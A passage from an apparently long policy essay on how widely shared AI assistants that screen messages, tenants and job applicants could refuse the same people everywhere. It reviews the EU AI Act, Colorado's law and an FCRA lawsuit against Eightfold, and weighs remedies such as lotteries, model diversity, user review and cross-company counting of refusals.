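Landlords of whole flats have less freedom to choose their tenants. The Fair Housing Act covers most of them, though it largely exempts owners who live in a building with four or fewer homes. An older civil rights law bars even those owners from refusing tenants because of race. Neither law protects someone refused because of an awkward opening line.

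The rules that do bind institutions are also in dispute. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the US Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel attacked the federal guidelines on disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for discriminatory results it didn't intend. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the doctrine was still lawful and enforceable.

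### The ban on social scoring

The AI Act bans some AI systems, including those used for social scoring. The social scoring ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies when the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the information came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what people did.

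The European Commission's original proposal applied this ban only to public authorities, but the final Act extends it to companies. The ban covers both selling and using such a system, so it could apply to an assistant's provider even though Anne is exempt. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

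The Act's ban is better suited to stopping a shared record than a shared model. A provider would come close to what the Act forbids if it kept a reliability score for everyone who wrote to its users, updated it after each exchange, and supplied it to both landlords and dating services, because someone's behaviour on a date could then affect whether they get a flat. An ordinary assistant that ranks forty enquiries once and keeps no score would be much harder to bring under the ban, since it doesn't evaluate anyone over time. However, a bias in the model's weights could still put the same woman last in thirty such rankings.

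### Duties that start in 2027

The Act's stricter duties, such as managing risks and providing for human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those for sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. Private letting and dating aren't listed. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states, so a general assistant may not be subject to these duties even if some users rank applicants with it.

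These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

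Colorado has also softened its law. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the state repealed its AI Act in May and replaced it with a version that takes effect in January 2027. The new version drops risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure. Someone could learn from a notice that an algorithm had judged her, but she still wouldn't know that other organisations were relying on the same algorithm.

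### Whether a summary can be a consumer report

A lawsuit filed on January 20, 2026 could go beyond notice by giving job applicants the right to see and dispute the scores that hiring software gives them. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software company whose customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. They allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from their applications and from outside sources, then scores each one from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". They argue, without alleging discrimination, that the scores are consumer reports, so applicants should have the same rights that Dana has with her tenant screening report.

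Eightfold denies this, telling the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). The case has since moved to federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action over Data Use*, 2026). In April the company asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). At the start of October, Mills still described the question as open.

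The Fair Credit Reporting Act would cover an assistant's summary of a stranger only if the summary met the Act's definition of a consumer report. A consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency about such things as someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life. Someone must also use it, or expect to use it, to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose listed in the Act. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for fees or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to third parties.

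"Unknown sender, possible scam" concerns Terry's character, but Anne is only deciding whether to read a letter, and the Act doesn't list that purpose. The purpose also mattered in a 2022 ruling on The Retail Equation, a company that helps shops decide whether to accept returned goods. The court dismissed a claim under the Act because the shops weren't giving customers credit, even though the company called itself a consumer reporting agency, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022).

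A summary of a prospective tenant comes closer to being covered, since the Act already covers tenant screening reports, but it is unclear whether the assistant's maker supplies a report or just a tool. Kistler and Bhaumik cite 2024 CFPB guidance on software for employers. Under that guidance, a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if its scores used data from public sources or other customers, not only from the employer receiving them. By that test, an assistant that reads only a landlord's inbox is probably a tool, while one that looks up all forty enquirers online and scores them might be producing reports. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the bureau withdrew dozens of such documents the following year.

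Developers would have other defences. The Act exempts information solely about a person's dealings with whoever makes the report, and the National Law Review suggests the court may consider this exemption for hiring tools. In 2015 a judge dismissed a suit over a LinkedIn feature that helped employers find a candidate's former colleagues (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015)). The judge reasoned that LinkedIn collected its members' information to share it as they wished, not to make consumer reports. The maker of a free assistant could also argue that it charges no fee.

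An ordinary summary of a letter is therefore very unlikely to be a consumer report. A paid service that researches tenants and scores them for landlords could well be one, whatever its maker calls it. If so, the woman looking for a flat would at least get a notice that the service had ranked her, even if her file contained no errors.

### Letting some refused people through

Developers could reduce exclusion without waiting for any of these laws. The simplest way is to make each assistant ignore its own verdict now and then. Suppose a shared verdict refuses 20% of people, and each assistant lets a refused person through one time in ten. The chance of being refused by all ten assistants is then

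0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

so the share of people with ten refusals falls from 20% to about 7%. Each assistant also lets through a tenth of the fraudsters it has caught, since it can't tell them from the honest people it has misjudged. A fraudster can write to ten people too, so more than a tenth of them eventually reach somebody.

| Chance that an assistant lets a refused person through | People refused by all ten | Caught fraudsters who reach at least one of ten users |
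|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 12% | 40% |
| 10% | 7% | 65% |
| 25% | 1% | 94% |

Shared warnings would limit losses from fraud. In the earlier example of 10,000 strangers approaching thirty households, identical assistants that passed on warnings let fraudsters cheat only five households, but all thirty households refused about 100 honest people. If each assistant let through one in ten of the people it would otherwise refuse, about 48 households would lose money and about four honest people would still be refused everywhere. Thirty separate judgments would give almost the same result, including the extra victims.

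Each copy of a model has to make its random draw independently. If every copy used the same random number for Terry, they would all let him through or all reject him. The assistant should also keep its draw for each sender, because otherwise a spammer could resend the same message until a new draw let it through.

This would take up Anne's time. About 87 of the 865 messages her assistant discards over a few years would come back, and she would want only one of them. She would probably turn the feature off. A less time-consuming version would use the lottery only near the cut-off, where the model's scores are least reliable. That would help the woman who scored 69 when the pass mark was 70, but not the man who scored 20. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a related method, awarding some grants by lottery among applications that have passed a basic check.

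A lottery for a flat mostly changes who loses. If the landlord still reads only five enquiries, any low-ranked applicant the lottery moves into those five displaces someone else. This may be fairer when their claims are nearly equal, and the landlord might learn something about people his assistant underrates. A lottery helps more with letters, because replying to Terry needn't stop anyone else from getting a reply.

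### Buying a different model

A landlord who worries about making the same judgments as other landlords could choose an assistant from a less popular company. CMS advises employers to ask vendors about their market share and training data. This is harder for a private user, who may not know which model an assistant runs on.

Even a truly different model may help less than expected, because models from different companies share many errors. Suppose two models' scores have a correlation of .65, which is about what Kim and colleagues found for errors in rating résumés. If each model refuses the lowest-scoring 20% of people, the second has about a 53% chance of refusing someone the first model refuses, compared with 20% if the models were independent.

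The gap widens as more models are added. If five models all have that correlation with one another, about 4.3% of people will be refused by all five, compared with 20% if everyone uses one model and 0.03% if the five are independent. Using five suppliers instead of one therefore removes about four-fifths of the exclusion, which is worthwhile, but the remaining rate is more than a hundred times the independent rate. The true figure could be higher, because models also agree about people's real merits.

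An individual landlord has little reason to help limit exclusion, since the benefit would go to enquirers he may never meet. A regulator could require large platforms to offer a choice of models, but most users might then pick the same model because it is the best.

### Training assistants on different examples

Post-training shapes an assistant's manners and preferences, so developers could make their models less alike by using different examples and different human raters at that stage. The best reason to try this is Bone and colleagues' finding that post-training roughly tripled the share of applicants whom nearly all of their ten models passed over. They also cite a study by Wu and others, which found that training on human ratings made models' output much more alike in creative tasks such as storytelling.

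Research by Itzhak and others, which Bone and colleagues also cite, found that the text a model first learns from influences its biases more than later training does. If so, models given separate post-training data would still share much of their bias. Separately collected data can also produce the same bias, since raters hired by five companies may all find the same kind of letter suspicious.

A developer that did less post-training might reduce the penalty for older applicants, but its models would get worse at matching skills to jobs. Developers that gave up the widely used public collections of training examples would have to pay for their own, and good examples are expensive to collect.

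An experiment could settle much of this at modest cost. Researchers could take one freely available text predictor, train five assistants from it on five separate sets of examples, and train another five on different samples of a single set. If all of the first five refused fewer of the same invented tenants than all of the second five did, separate data would be worth paying for. If the numbers were about the same, developers would do better to examine the text used to train the original predictor.

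### Showing users what the assistant discarded

The assistant could show its user a weekly list of discarded enquiries, with each sender's own opening words, or put one low-ranked enquiry beside the top five. Unlike a lottery, this leaves the decision to the user, and thirty users with different tastes would overrule the assistant on different enquiries.

The main drawback is the attention required. Anne wants so few of her discarded messages that a full list is little use to her. A short list of doubtful cases would be better. If half of the ten wanted messages were in the tenth of the discards that the assistant classified with the least confidence, she would find one for about every 17 messages she read, compared with one in 87 on the full list. Terry's letter might still be missing from the short list, because the model may have wrongly discarded it with high confidence.

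The list's presentation could matter as much as its contents. In So's experiment, a risk score that added no information made landlords refuse many more tenants. A list headed "possible scams" might likewise make Anne turn away more senders. Showing her "I worked with your father" without a label would give her a better chance to recognise something the assistant couldn't know. This is only an inference from tenant reports, but a trial could easily test it by showing half the users the label and the other half the sender's words.

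### Letting judged people answer

If people knew when an assistant had misjudged them, they could correct some of the mistakes themselves. An assistant could send a short notice when it discards a first message, or ask the sender a question before deciding. If it asked "How did you know her father?", Terry could name the print works. Phones that screen calls already ask strangers why they are calling.

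Notices to every rejected sender would mostly go to spammers, who would learn that the address works and which wording fails. They could also reveal something about the user. Asking senders a question has milder versions of the same problems, and a fraudster with a language model can produce a plausible answer in seconds. A question would work best when the user can check the answer, such as the name of a mutual friend.

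People can be given access to a file only if one exists. An assistant that had found the false forum post about Terry could show him the page it relied on and let him reply to it. An assistant that relied only on its weights would have no comparable source to show him.

The woman looking for a flat can already test her enquiry by opening an account with the same assistant and asking it to rank hers among several invented ones. If hers comes last every time, she can rewrite it. The test won't include a landlord's instructions or history, and she will only think to try it if she already suspects the assistant. If many people used it, their letters would also become more alike, and fraudsters can use it as easily as she can.

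A developer could learn more from complaints about unanswered letters than any one person could. If it invited people to submit those letters and ran them through its model, it might notice that the model kept ranking letters with a certain kind of phrasing last, and correct the model.

### Counting refusals across companies

Nobody can properly judge these designs until somebody counts how many people are refused everywhere. One company can't do this alone, because if Terry writes to ten people who use five companies' assistants, each company sees only a few of his letters. Bommasani and colleagues, who had one vendor's records for many employers, note that studies of single employers can't show whether rejection by one firm predicts rejection by another.

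Pooling the companies' records, the obvious solution, would create a central file of everyone whom anyone's assistant had turned away. The file would resemble Ian Kerr's card index, but with millions of names, and a leak or a change of policy could turn it into a working blacklist. Replacing email addresses with codes wouldn't be enough, because anyone who knew a person's address and the method could work out the code and look that person up.

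Cryptographic methods can let several companies calculate how many people appear on all their lists of refusals without showing one another the lists. The companies could publish only the total, with a little random noise added so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was included. This takes computing time, and the companies would have to agree on what counts as a refusal. The count would also miss people who use several addresses, and totals for a small town might need so much noise that they would be useless.

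Checking for discrimination is harder still, because it requires sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. Under the European Union's amended rules, a provider may exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including that no other party gets access to the data. Five companies could each use this permission to examine their own assistants, but not to pool their data and find out whether the people refused by all five belonged mostly to one group.

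Under the same regulation, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems directly, can order companies to give access to their systems and keep relevant data. It can also appoint outside experts. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which sets no limit on how many people may be refused by every decision-maker.

Testing assistants with invented enquiries avoids most of the privacy problem. A regulator or a university could write letters from 1,000 fictitious tenants and give the same letters to five companies' assistants. If each assistant refused 20% and they judged independently, probably none of the 1,000 would be refused by all five. With a correlation of .65 between the models' scores, about 43 would be refused by all five, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Researchers would need access on terms that let them publish unfavourable results.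 The Pymetrics agreement, which gave the company no veto, is a good precedent, and Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create more ways for independent researchers to get such access.

If the results are published badly, a company that sees its assistant disagree with four others might treat the disagreement as an error and adjust its model to match them. The test should therefore include some letters with known right answers, such as honest letters that look suspicious, so that companies can correct mistakes without removing other differences between their assistants.

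Tests with invented tenants can't show how many real people go without a home, because that depends on how many landlords use assistants and how closely they follow the assistants' advice. No company knows every landlord a flat hunter has written to, but the flat hunter does. Researchers could ask a few thousand flat hunters to record their enquiries and the replies, then ask the landlords whether an assistant had sorted the enquiries. They would link records only with the consent of everyone involved.
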